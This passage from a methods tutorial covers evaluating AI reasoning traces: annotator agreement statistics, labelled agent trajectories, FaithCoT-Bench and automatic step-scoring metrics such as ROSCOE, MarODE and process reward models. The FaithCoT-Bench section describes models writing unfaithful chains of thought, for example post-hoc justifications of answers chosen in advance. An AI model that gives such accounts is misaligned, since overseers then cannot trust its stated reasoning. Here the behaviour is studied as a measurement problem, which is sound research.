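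Annotators tend to agree less when the labels draw finer distinctions. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), two people labelled 90 quotes from agent trajectories. Their agreement was 86% on broad categories but only 48% on subcategories. Annotators should therefore practise on a small batch first, so that the evaluator can rewrite or merge the labels that cause disagreement. The evaluator should then measure agreement on a fresh batch, because the annotators have already discussed the practice examples.

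At least two people should label some of the data independently. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, had a second annotator label 30% of the trajectories from three agents, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Annotators had to cite the steps that supported each label. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 2,264 actions and the majority decided. The *ParanoiaEval* experts instead discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

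A majority vote is a quick way to settle disagreements between annotators, but it can overrule the only one who noticed an error. Discussion may reveal the error, but a confident annotator may also persuade the others even when wrong. The evaluator should keep the original labels in either case, because measuring the annotators' reliability requires labels they made independently.

### Agreement beyond chance

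Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 thoughts:

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 70 | 10 |
| A: unfaithful | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 82 thoughts. This sounds high, but two people who both label most thoughts "faithful" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A labels 80% of the thoughts faithful and B labels 78% faithful. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would choose "faithful" 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of the time and "unfaithful" 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of the time. So pₑ = 0.668, and

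κ = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.152 / 0.332 ≈ 0.46.

The annotators' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect. They are less consistent with the rarer label, "unfaithful". Of the 30 thoughts that at least one annotator labelled unfaithful, they agreed on only 12 (40%). Evaluators usually want to find the unfaithful thoughts, and the 70 easy agreements on faithful ones hide this inconsistency.

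Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If the annotators had the same 18 disagreements but agreed that 41 thoughts were faithful and 41 were unfaithful, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa would be 0.64. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators judged whether agents had fully completed their tasks, and agreed on 98.6% of one agent's trajectories and 97.7% of another's. The kappas were 0.86 and 0.88, so the agent with higher raw agreement had the lower kappa. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 90% for the first agent and 81% for the second.

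For this reason, an evaluator should publish the whole table of counts along with kappa. A confidence interval is also useful. Kappa's standard error is roughly √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), which is 0.116 in the worked example, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.68. A hundred thoughts are too few to tell poor agreement from fairly good agreement. With three or more annotators, Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction. *When Actions Go Off-Task* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84.

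Annotators can make the same mistake, so a high kappa does not show that their labels are correct. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed the failed trajectories and decided each label. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. If both started from the same draft, it may account for some of their agreement.

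A low kappa does not show who is wrong. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and the model GPT-OSS-120B labelled what the agent was doing in each of 56 steps. Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model found reasoning in 18 steps and the person in eight. Without a second human annotator, the study can't show whether the model misapplied the category or the category was vague. Badave and colleagues report a kappa of 0.456 between their LLM judge and human reviewers, almost the same as in the worked example. The judge found errors in 79% of trajectories and the reviewers in 68%.

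### Hand-labelled agent trajectories

In the 2022 ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of 200 attempts by the model PaLM-540B at HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Half the attempts used ReAct, which let the model search Wikipedia, and half used a chain of thought alone. Each half contained 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

Among the correct answers, only three ReAct trajectories (6%) and seven chains of thought (14%) contained invented facts or reasoning. The difference was much larger among the wrong answers, where invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, were more common in ReAct (47% of failures, against 16% for chain of thought). For both methods, more than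 a quarter of the "wrong" answers were right but did not match the wording of the answer key.

Bouzenia and Pradel used a much more detailed scheme in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They sampled 40 trajectories from each of three agents that repair software: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten of each agent's trajectories succeeded. The 120 trajectories contain 2,822 iterations, each with a thought, an action and a result. They labelled five relations between these parts, which gives about 14,000 pairs.

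| Pair | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Thought and its action | Alignment, misalignment |
| Thought and next thought | Follow-up, refinement, redundancy, divergence, contradiction |
| Action and next action | Follow-up, refinement, repetition, divergence |
| Result and next thought | Follow-up, refinement, no influence, misinterpretation |
| Result and next action | Informative, triggering, no influence |

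The labels came from open coding, in which researchers start without a fixed list and add categories as they notice recurring patterns. Some of the authors labelled each pair and discussed the unclear ones with the others. The paper mentions checks of agreement between annotators, but its account of the labelling gives no kappa, so it is hard to know how consistently other people would distinguish, for example, a follow-up from a refinement.

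Misaligned thoughts and actions were rare, and more common in failed runs. Repeated actions followed the same pattern:

| Agent | Misaligned, successful runs | Misaligned, failed runs | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

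One misalignment occurred in the RepairAgent run that contained contradictory statements about whether a bug was fixed. The agent had found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued to iteration 38, although the correct patch was available at iteration 6.

Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that even a single misalignment can cause failure or raise costs. The case above supports the point about costs, but the link with failure is weaker than it looks. Misalignments appeared in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and 1 of its 10 successful runs, but the failed runs were longer, averaging 40 iterations against 22, so they had more chances to contain one. At a constant rate of 1.4% per iteration, 43% of 40-iteration runs and 27% of 22-iteration runs would contain at least one misalignment.

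The sample of successes is also small. If the 13 runs with misalignments were distributed at random among the 40, one or none would fall among the ten successes about 8% of the time. AutoCodeRover averages six iterations per run, so its zero for successful runs is based on only about 60 pairs.

Some of the other relations have no simple link with failure. In the paper's own figures, RepairAgent misinterprets results in 4.0% of pairs in successful runs and 3.3% in failed ones, although the paper states that agents do this more often in failed runs.

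Annotators could judge all these relations from the log because it contained both halves of each pair. But an aligned pair does not show that the thought caused the action, since the agent might have taken the same action without that thought.

### FaithCoT-Bench

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, annotators judge faithfulness itself. The benchmark has 378 questions: 100 on logic (from LogiQA), 100 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 100 on algebra (AQuA) and 78 on biomedicine (Humanity's Last Exam). Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions, and two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the traces.

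The experts were instructed to read the question, the trace and the answer, and to decide whether the trace reflected the model's internal reasoning, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They labelled each trace 0 for unfaithful, 1 for faithful or 2 for uncertain, and added a short explanation. Unfaithful traces fell into two groups. "Post-hoc reasoning" justifies an answer the model had already chosen, and a "spurious reasoning chain" has gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The experts later divided these groups into eight signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%), where the trace gives a long argument for the chosen option but little discussion of the others.

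The two experts first worked independently, then discussed disagreements and low-confidence cases, and finally checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they could not resolve. Their final agreement, measured after the discussions, ranged from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 across the four question sets. Because it reflects consensus on the cases they kept, it does not measure how often a third expert would independently choose the same labels.

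According to the paper's counts, 389 of 1,183 traces (33%) were unfaithful, including 23% of those with correct answers and 52% of those with wrong answers. Unfaithful traces were more common on harder questions, at 18% on easy LogiQA questions and 38% on hard ones. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) counted the labels in the released data and found lower rates of 26% overall (340 of 1,303), 14% for correct answers and 45% for wrong ones.

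They also found that the documentation had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, an error that the benchmark's team fixed in July 2026. Anyone who had trusted the documentation would have reversed the two groups. The code for "unfaithful" is also inconsistent, since the instruction sheet uses 0 and the paper's published examples use 1. It is worth reading a few traces next to their codes before analysing someone else's labels.

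The benchmark compares eleven automatic detectors with the expert labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four question sets. The open models are Llama and Qwen, and the closed models are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

| Detector | What it does | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Guesses | 40 | 25 |
| Perplexity | Measures how predictable the text is | 37 | – |
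| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors and checks whether the answer changes | 52 | 38 |
| Option shuffling | Reorders the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Removing steps | Deletes steps and checks the answer | 37 | 35 |
| Early answering | Makes the model answer before it finishes reasoning | 45 | 37 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords steps and checks the answer | 39 | 40 |
| Answer tracing | Follows the answer's probability from step to step | 47 | – |
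| Information gain | Measures how far the question makes the trace more predictable | 38 | – |
| Step judge | Has an LLM look for errors in each step | 64 | 45 |
| Faithfulness judge | Has an LLM judge the whole trace | 72 | 52 |

F1 can make a detector look better than it is. On a set where one trace in three is unfaithful, a detector that flags every trace has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 50 out of 100. Most of the methods score lower than that. The faithfulness judge came first in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On the logic and algebra questions, its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.30 to 0.67.

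However, the judge and the experts read the same text, and the paper's judge prompt contains the same three labels as the experts' sheet, with very similar definitions. Their agreement may therefore show only that the judge can imitate the experts. By contrast, the methods that alter the trace measure how the model responds.

Angdembay and colleagues tested how much this detection depended on whether the answer was correct. They used AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen unfaithful trace higher than a randomly chosen faithful one; guessing gives 0.5. Treating wrong answers as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70. Of the methods they tried, only an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) did better, reaching 0.78 without being given the correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.83 on traces with correct answers and 0.68 on traces with wrong answers. No other method was detectably better than chance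 on the wrong-answer traces.

Correctness predicts the labels well, as expected when 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. Models may rationalize more on questions they can't answer correctly. The experts may also have noticed an error and become suspicious of the whole trace, despite their instructions. The labels alone can't separate these explanations.

A metric based on removing steps even gave higher scores to the traces labelled unfaithful. Faithful traces should score higher, because their answers should depend more on the written steps. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, such as the 96 rolls in the bakery problem. They found the same reversal on traces where a planted hint had changed the answer, a test that did not rely on the experts' labels, so the disagreement is at least partly due to the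 metric.

### What a reader cannot see

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human labels of faithfulness, arguing that readers can rate only plausibility. *FaithCoT-Bench* accepts that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, but argues that unfaithfulness often leaves visible signs.

One of the benchmark's examples shows how uncertain those signs can be. The question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and has kept that meaning, concluded that it did not stand for "cessation of motor activity" or any other phrase, and chose the correct option. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to see what it overturned. Even a real gap in the reasoning would show only that the trace was incoherent. The reason recorded for another trace was "Seems to be using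 post-hoc reasoning", which is worded as a guess.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a trace influence later parts. They gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The traces were about grade-school mathematics problems, so the content was easy to follow. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. The researchers had found the right answer by removing sentences and rerunning the model.

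Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Agreement was therefore a poor sign of accuracy, and a high kappa on faithfulness labels does not prove that the labels are correct. Participants' accuracy also varied by model, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B.

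The test is harsh. In one trace, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model went on to write a different sentence. The test counts such a change even if the final answer stays the same. It also excludes the sentence just before the target, where a dependency may be easiest to see. The result shows that readers cannot trace the influence of one sentence on another, but they may still be able to identify the calculation that an answer depends on.

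In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's actual importance by how much it changed the model's chance of reaching the same final answer. They estimated this chance by having the model continue the trace many times from each point, and counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. In the main test set of mathematics problems, only 1.8% of the steps written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B were consequential.

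Similarly worded reasoning steps can have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

The judges in this study were language models, not people. The researchers scored them on how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest, and estimated the highest score possible given measurement noise. The best judge scored about one-ninth of that maximum on the main test set and one-sixth on another.

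Training models on the measured importance of steps helped, mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. On those traces they scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. On traces that ended in a correct answer they scored at most 0.10, with a ceiling of 0.51 or more. Errors may be easier to recognize than the step that made a solution work. The study did not test whether people would do better, but it is a bad sign for human labelling that even models trained on measured examples could predict so little from the text.

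An annotator's label and this measure can differ without either being wrong. An annotator would call the step 96 − 70 = 26 important because the bakery solution needs it. But if the model would always reach 13 from that point anyway, writing the step does not change its chance of doing so, and the measured importance is zero. A labelling guide that uses the word "importance" has to specify which sense applies.

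### Which labels to trust

People are most reliable when they can check a step against something in front of them. They can judge groundedness if they have the source or the log, and validity if they know the subject well enough to redo the step. They can also compare a thought with the action that followed it. They can judge coherence only partly, because they can see contradictions in the text but not what it omits.

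In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this difference with 800 online workers. Each worker read one trace that justified a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Workers reported an error in 69% of the traces with an inserted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5% of the unaltered traces. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, and people who agreed with the model's verdict tended to report fewer errors.

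These were casual readers with no training. Two annotators who knew which error to look for confirmed it in 95.8% of the altered traces, with a kappa of 0.84. Their task was much easier than finding an unknown error, but the contrast suggests that a guide should include a separate question for each kind of error. For omissions, annotators can list what the conclusion depends on and then look for each item in the trace.

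Annotators can also label verbalization reliably once they know what to look for, such as the answer-key note in the bakery example. They can only guess whether the note changed the answer, whether the model had chosen its answer before it began to write, or how much a step improved its chances of answering correctly. An evaluator who still wants annotators' impressions of these things could use a label like "appears to justify an answer chosen in advance", which describes what they can report.

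## Scoring the steps of a trace automatically

Labelling steps by hand is slow, and few tasks come with a log that a script can check, so large evaluations usually score steps with an automatic metric. Common metrics compute quite different quantities, so one that reliably catches a misquoted number may miss a bad inference.

### What the metrics compute

If the correct solution is known and simple, a program can compare the trace with it. The bakery solution is a small graph in which 12 and 8 lead to 96, 96 and 70 lead to 26, and 26 and 2 lead to 13. A starting number that is not in the problem breaks groundedness, a wrong result breaks validity, a step out of order breaks coherence, and a step that is not in the graph has no utility. Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that this approach extends to commonsense questions or more advanced mathematics, which are hard to draw as graphs. It also penalizes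 unexpected solutions. A model might halve 96 and 70 to get 48 and 35, then subtract to get 13. Every step is correct, but the graph contains only the multiplication that gives 96.

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. It tests a step's groundedness when the premise is the problem or a document, and the step's validity when the premise is the earlier steps.

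Token uncertainty uses the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token. The entropy at one position is H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over the vocabulary. If the model is evenly split between "26" and "36", the entropy is 1 bit. If "26" is correct but the model gives it a probability of 1% and "36" the other 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Evaluators mostly use low entropy as a sign of groundedness, so a confident mistake like this can pass as grounded. A variant groups answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy, so that a choice between two wordings does not count as doubt.

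A process reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that gives each step a number. The training labels determine what the number measures. For the PRM800K dataset, people marked whether each step was correct, so a model trained on it estimates validity. Math-Shepherd instead had a model finish the solution many times from each step and used the share of correct answers as the label, which measures utility.

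An LLM judge can rate a whole trace, find the first wrong step, or assess one step at a time. Some systems combine the last two by writing a critique and then producing a score from it. The table follows Lee and Hockenmaier's count of published uses, so it doesn't show which ones work.

| Metric | Groundedness | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or graph matching | Some | Some | Some | Some |
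| Entailment model | Common | Common | Some | Some |
| Token uncertainty | Common | – | – | Some |
| Conditional V-information | – | Some | – | Common |
| Process reward model | Some | Common | Some | Common |
| LLM judge | Common | Common | Common | Common |

None of these measures faithfulness, although some detectors of unfaithfulness use the same tools.

### Conditional V-information

V-information measures how much easier one text makes it to predict another. The V stands for the family of models that does the predicting, since a text is informative only to a model that can use it. For a question q, a step t and an answer a,

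CVI(t → a | q) = −log₂ g′(a | q) + log₂ g(a | q, t),

where g′ is a model trained to predict the answer from the question alone, and g is one trained to predict it from the question and the step. If g′ gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 and g gives it 0.80, the step adds 2 − 0.32 = 1.68 bits. A step that leaves the probability unchanged adds nothing, and one that lowers it has a negative score.

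The score measures a step's utility, meaning how much it raises the probability of the answer, and not its validity. Suppose the bakery trace contained the line "12 trays and 1 more makes 13, so 13 bags". If this line raised the probability of 13 from 0.25 to 0.80, it would score the same 1.68 bits as a correct calculation. A valid step can also score zero, if the model could predict the answer as well without it.

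A useful step can also score poorly. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 0.25 to 0.20 after a line that sets up the problem, then rises to 0.80 after the next line. The two steps score −0.32 and 2.00 bits. These still add up to the overall gain of 1.68 bits, provided the same model computes all the probabilities, but the second line gets all the credit for progress that the first may have made possible.

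### ROSCOE and ReCEval

Two early sets of metrics still serve as baselines. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, defined 18 scores in four groups: alignment with the source text, overall similarity, logical inference and language quality. The alignment scores turn each sentence into a vector and compare directions. For step hᵢ and source sentences sⱼ,

align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2.

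The mean over all steps is called "faithfulness", but in the terms used here it is a rough measure of groundedness, because "It sells 60 rolls in the morning" is probably very close to the same sentence with 70 instead of 60. The logical scores use an entailment model and take the worst case. For example, one score is one minus the highest probability that any two steps contradict each other.

To test the scores, the team damaged correct solutions in 12 ways and computed Somers' D. Across all pairs of one intact and one damaged trace, D is the share in which the intact trace scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. If three intact traces score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and three damaged ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the intact trace scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so D = 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores give a D of 0 on average. With only two classes, D equals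 2 × AUROC − 1.

ROSCOE's best group of scores reached between 0.79 and 1.00 on six sets of damaged solutions, but only 0.54 to 0.82 on five sets of model-written traces in which experts had marked the errors. Both ranges overstate typical performance, because each value is the highest over many scores and error types. The same score could also mean different things in different datasets. A cut-off of about 0.95 that detected repeated steps in one dataset would have flagged nearly every trace in another, damaged or not.

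*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into premises and a conclusion. An entailment model tests whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the conclusion contradicts anything earlier. Conditional V-information measures how much the step adds towards the model's own answer, so a step that leads firmly to a wrong answer scores well. A trace gets the score of its worst step. On damaged science explanations, ReCEval raised Somers' D for detecting invented content from 0.62 to 0.89. It was worse than ROSCOE at detecting verbatim repetition (0.66 against 0.83), and it reached only 0.36 for the overall quality of model-written solutions to school mathematics problems.

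Researchers still use ROSCOE to compare current models, but the comparisons have revealed little. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored traces by four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on four datasets. On each dataset, the four models' "faithfulness" scores were within 0.03 of each other. The score is probably too coarse to separate the models, though they may be equally well grounded.

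### Traces corrupted by degrees

Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, argue that ROSCOE's near-perfect results reflect the particular damage it was built to detect. Their replacement, MarODE, is the average of three parts:

MarODE = ⅓C + ⅓Q + ⅓E.

C, for coherence, is calculated by simulating random walks that jump between steps, with jumps to steps of similar content more likely. C is the share of jumps that land on a neighbouring step. Half of Q is a penalty for repeated words. The other half tracks a "belief" p that starts at 0.5, rises when a step follows from the previous one and falls when the step contradicts it. The belief changes according to dp/dt = ρ(S − 0.5)p(1 − p), where S is the output of an entailment model, scaled from 0 to 1, and ρ is a constant that sets the speed. E compares each step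 with the most similar sentence in the supplied evidence.

The team had five open models write reasoning about 8,600 political claims, then assigned each trace 0 to 6 edits from a list of 14. A trace with k edits got the label 1 − 0.1k. Across the five models, Somers' D between each method's scores and these labels was 0.24 to 0.29 for MarODE, 0.06 to 0.10 for the average of ROSCOE's groups, 0.03 to 0.04 for an LLM judge and at most 0.05 for ReCEval.

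MarODE's lead is large in relative terms, but a D of 0.29 means it correctly orders two traces with different amounts of damage only about 65% of the time. The labels count every edit as equally harmful, although some errors damage reasoning more than others. The judge was Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, so its result doesn't show how a strong judge would perform. Against expert ratings of 600 traces from four other datasets, MarODE's D ranged from 0.17 to 0.34, and ReCEval beat it on one of the four.

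Still, grading the damage is better than just labelling traces as damaged or intact, because it shows whether a score keeps falling as a trace gets worse. The drop in ROSCOE's results is also a good reason to test any metric on edits its designers did not choose, even if part of the drop comes from averaging ROSCOE's scores instead of reporting the best one.

### REVEAL, ProcessBench and PRMBench

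Three benchmarks with labels on individual steps have become the usual tests for these metrics.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a set of 1,002 answers to 704 general-knowledge questions, with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against up to three Wikipedia passages and inferences against the earlier steps, assuming when they checked inferences that all stated facts were true. Five people labelled each item. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences), and the team moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement to a separate set.

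The main scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label:

| Method | Does the passage support the step? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (T5, 11B) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |

The entailment model was the best at judging groundedness and the worst at judging validity. It had been trained on simple factual claims and labelled too many inferences incorrect, whereas the larger models labelled too many correct.

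Judging each step separately also worked much better than judging the whole trace at once. When the team combined each model's judgments of individual steps, GPT-3's score for whole traces rose from 35.6 to 71.9 and PaLM 2 L's from 61.9 to 76.4.

A step labeled "unsupported" in REVEAL can still be true. Of 40 unsupported steps the team checked, 21 were factually correct. These had been labeled unsupported mostly because the passages were off topic or left out background knowledge.

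The task in *ProcessBench* is to identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or to state that there is none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four sources, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked only the first error, which avoids the question of how to label later steps that build on it. Three annotators had to agree on the step, and if the first three disagreed, the team added up to two more. The team left out the solutions that never reached agreement, about 30% of the total.

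The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, rather than of precision and recall. A judge that scores 30% and 90%, respectively, gets an F1 of 45, and one that always answers "no error" gets 0.

| Source | Correct answers with a flawed trace | Math-Shepherd | Model trained on PRM800K | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
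| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 47.9 | 68.2 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 29.5 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 23.8 | 44.3 | 53.5 | 82.4 |

In the last row, 259 of the 500 solutions with correct answers (51.8%) contain an error. These solutions come from open models from 2024 working on very hard problems, and a missing justification counts as an error. That, along with the models' progress since then, probably explains much of the gap from the 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found in 2026 models. The trend down the column is more general than this one figure. As problems get harder, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that the steps are correct.

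*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of error a metric can detect. GPT-4o modified correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce eight kinds of error, including redundant steps, circular arguments, contradictions and missing conditions. A ninth category contains alternative solutions with no errors. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the edits correct, so a few percent of the labels are probably wrong.

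The main score combines F1 for erroneous steps with F1 for correct ones, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8. Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini both scored 68.8 (o1-mini on a sample of 394 items), and the best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. Several models were strongly biased towards judging steps correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, correctly classified 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of erroneous ones.

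These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and results for newer ones are scattered. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared process reward models and still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall on ProcessBench, while a model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) organizes its tests by reasoning pattern instead of error type.

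Ling and colleagues ran their four models as judges on 600 PRMBench items:

| Judge | Step accuracy | F1 | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The high scores in the first two columns mean little, because about 84% of the steps in PRMBench are correct. A judge that approved every step would have a step accuracy of about 0.84 and, with correct steps as the target class, an F1 of about 0.91, and none of the four does better. (Given the accuracy, an F1 this high can't be for the erroneous steps.) The last column is more informative, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks last in it instead of first. All four are small or inexpensive models, and their figures are not comparable with the headline scores above.

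### Why a good metric for one criterion can fail at another

Checking a claim against a passage mostly means matching content, whereas checking an inference requires working out what the earlier steps imply. The difference is clearest in REVEAL's entailment model. Lee and Hockenmaier found only a weak relation between the two abilities across the methods tested on REVEAL. On PRMBench, they found a much closer relation between detecting contradictions, which they count as validity, and detecting missing conditions, which they count as coherence.

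Scores for utility and validity differ because of how developers make the training labels. Math-Shepherd, trained on labels based on reaching the right answer, averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels of correctness. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the labels depend on the model that produced them, because one model may usually recover from a step that causes another to fail. Second, flawed steps often lead to correct answers on hard problems, so the labels are wrong as measures of validity. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, keeping only the training examples that score well on both utility and validity produces a stronger model than using either criterion alone.

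A metric for validity may also fail to detect redundancy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on confidently stated errors in PRMBench but 50.4, no better than guessing, on redundant steps. Redundant steps are usually true, so training a model to approve true steps does not teach it to flag them.

Song and colleagues also had seven process reward models choose the best of eight solutions, and found no relation between the models' scores on this task and on PRMBench (D = −0.05). They take this as evidence that choosing right answers and finding wrong steps are different skills. The result is compatible with that, but the seven models' selection scores ranged only from 72.7 to 75.1, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

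### How the scores go wrong

How a trace is cut into steps affects nearly every metric. ProcessBench used a language model to redraw the step boundaries before labelling, because some models put a blank line after every clause and others wrote long paragraphs. It discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. MarODE's coherence component is especially sensitive to how steps are divided. If jumps between n steps were completely random, about 2/n of them would land on a neighbouring step, which is 67% for three steps and 20% for ten. Merging paragraphs into fewer steps can therefore raise the score even if the wording stays the same.

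A trace's score also depends on how its step scores are combined. Four steps that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.20 have a mean of 0.80, a minimum of 0.20 and a product of 0.16. In a long trace, the mean can stay high despite a fatal error, but the minimum and product tend to fall as traces get longer, even when every step is sound. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 64% of flawless fifty-step traces, if its mistakes are independent.

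Fluent wording is a problem mainly for metrics based on similarity or predictability. ROSCOE's language-quality group, which rewards predictable and grammatical text, had a D between −0.02 and 0.02 on the graded corruptions, which kept the text fluent. Process reward models are less affected by tone. On average, they did better on PRMBench's confidently stated errors than on any other kind, and worse on subtle alterations that leave a statement looking right.

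There is no agreed way to score errors that the model later corrects. Suppose a trace reads "96 − 70 = 36. Wait, that should be 26." A first-error rule marks the whole trace as wrong, although the final argument is sound. The benchmarks are of little help here because solutions average fewer than nine steps in ProcessBench and about 13 in PRMBench, while the reasoning of recent models can run to hundreds of steps. One workable approach is to label separately whether an error occurred and whether the final answer still depends on it.

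A judge may also be weaker than the model it judges. Even ProcessBench's annotators hesitated over olympiad problems they could not solve, until the team gave them reference solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.1 as a judge, while the 70B version averaged 52.7. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on grade-school problems but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH, so a test on easy problems alone would have made it look usable. Ling and colleagues found that giving the judge the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons on PRMBench. A full reference solution might help more, as it did for the annotators.

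### Checking a metric before relying on it

A published score rarely settles whether a metric will work on a new model and task. A check on local data takes a few days and can follow these steps:

1. Choose one criterion, and fix the rules for cutting steps, for combining their scores and for errors that the model corrects.
2. Collect traces from the model and task in question, and have people label them. Include plenty with correct answers and flawed steps, since a metric that only guesses whether the answer is right will fail on those.
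3. Make damaged copies of sound traces, with one kind of damage at a time. In the bakery trace, changing the 70 in step 3 to 60 tests groundedness, changing 26 to 36 in step 4 tests validity, deleting step 2 tests coherence, and adding a remark about seven trays tests utility. Carry a changed number through to the end in some copies, because otherwise the metric may detect only the contradiction it leaves behind.
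4. Add copies with one, two, three or more errors, and copies with harmless changes such as a paraphrase or a different paragraph break. The score should fall steadily in the first group and stay put in the second.
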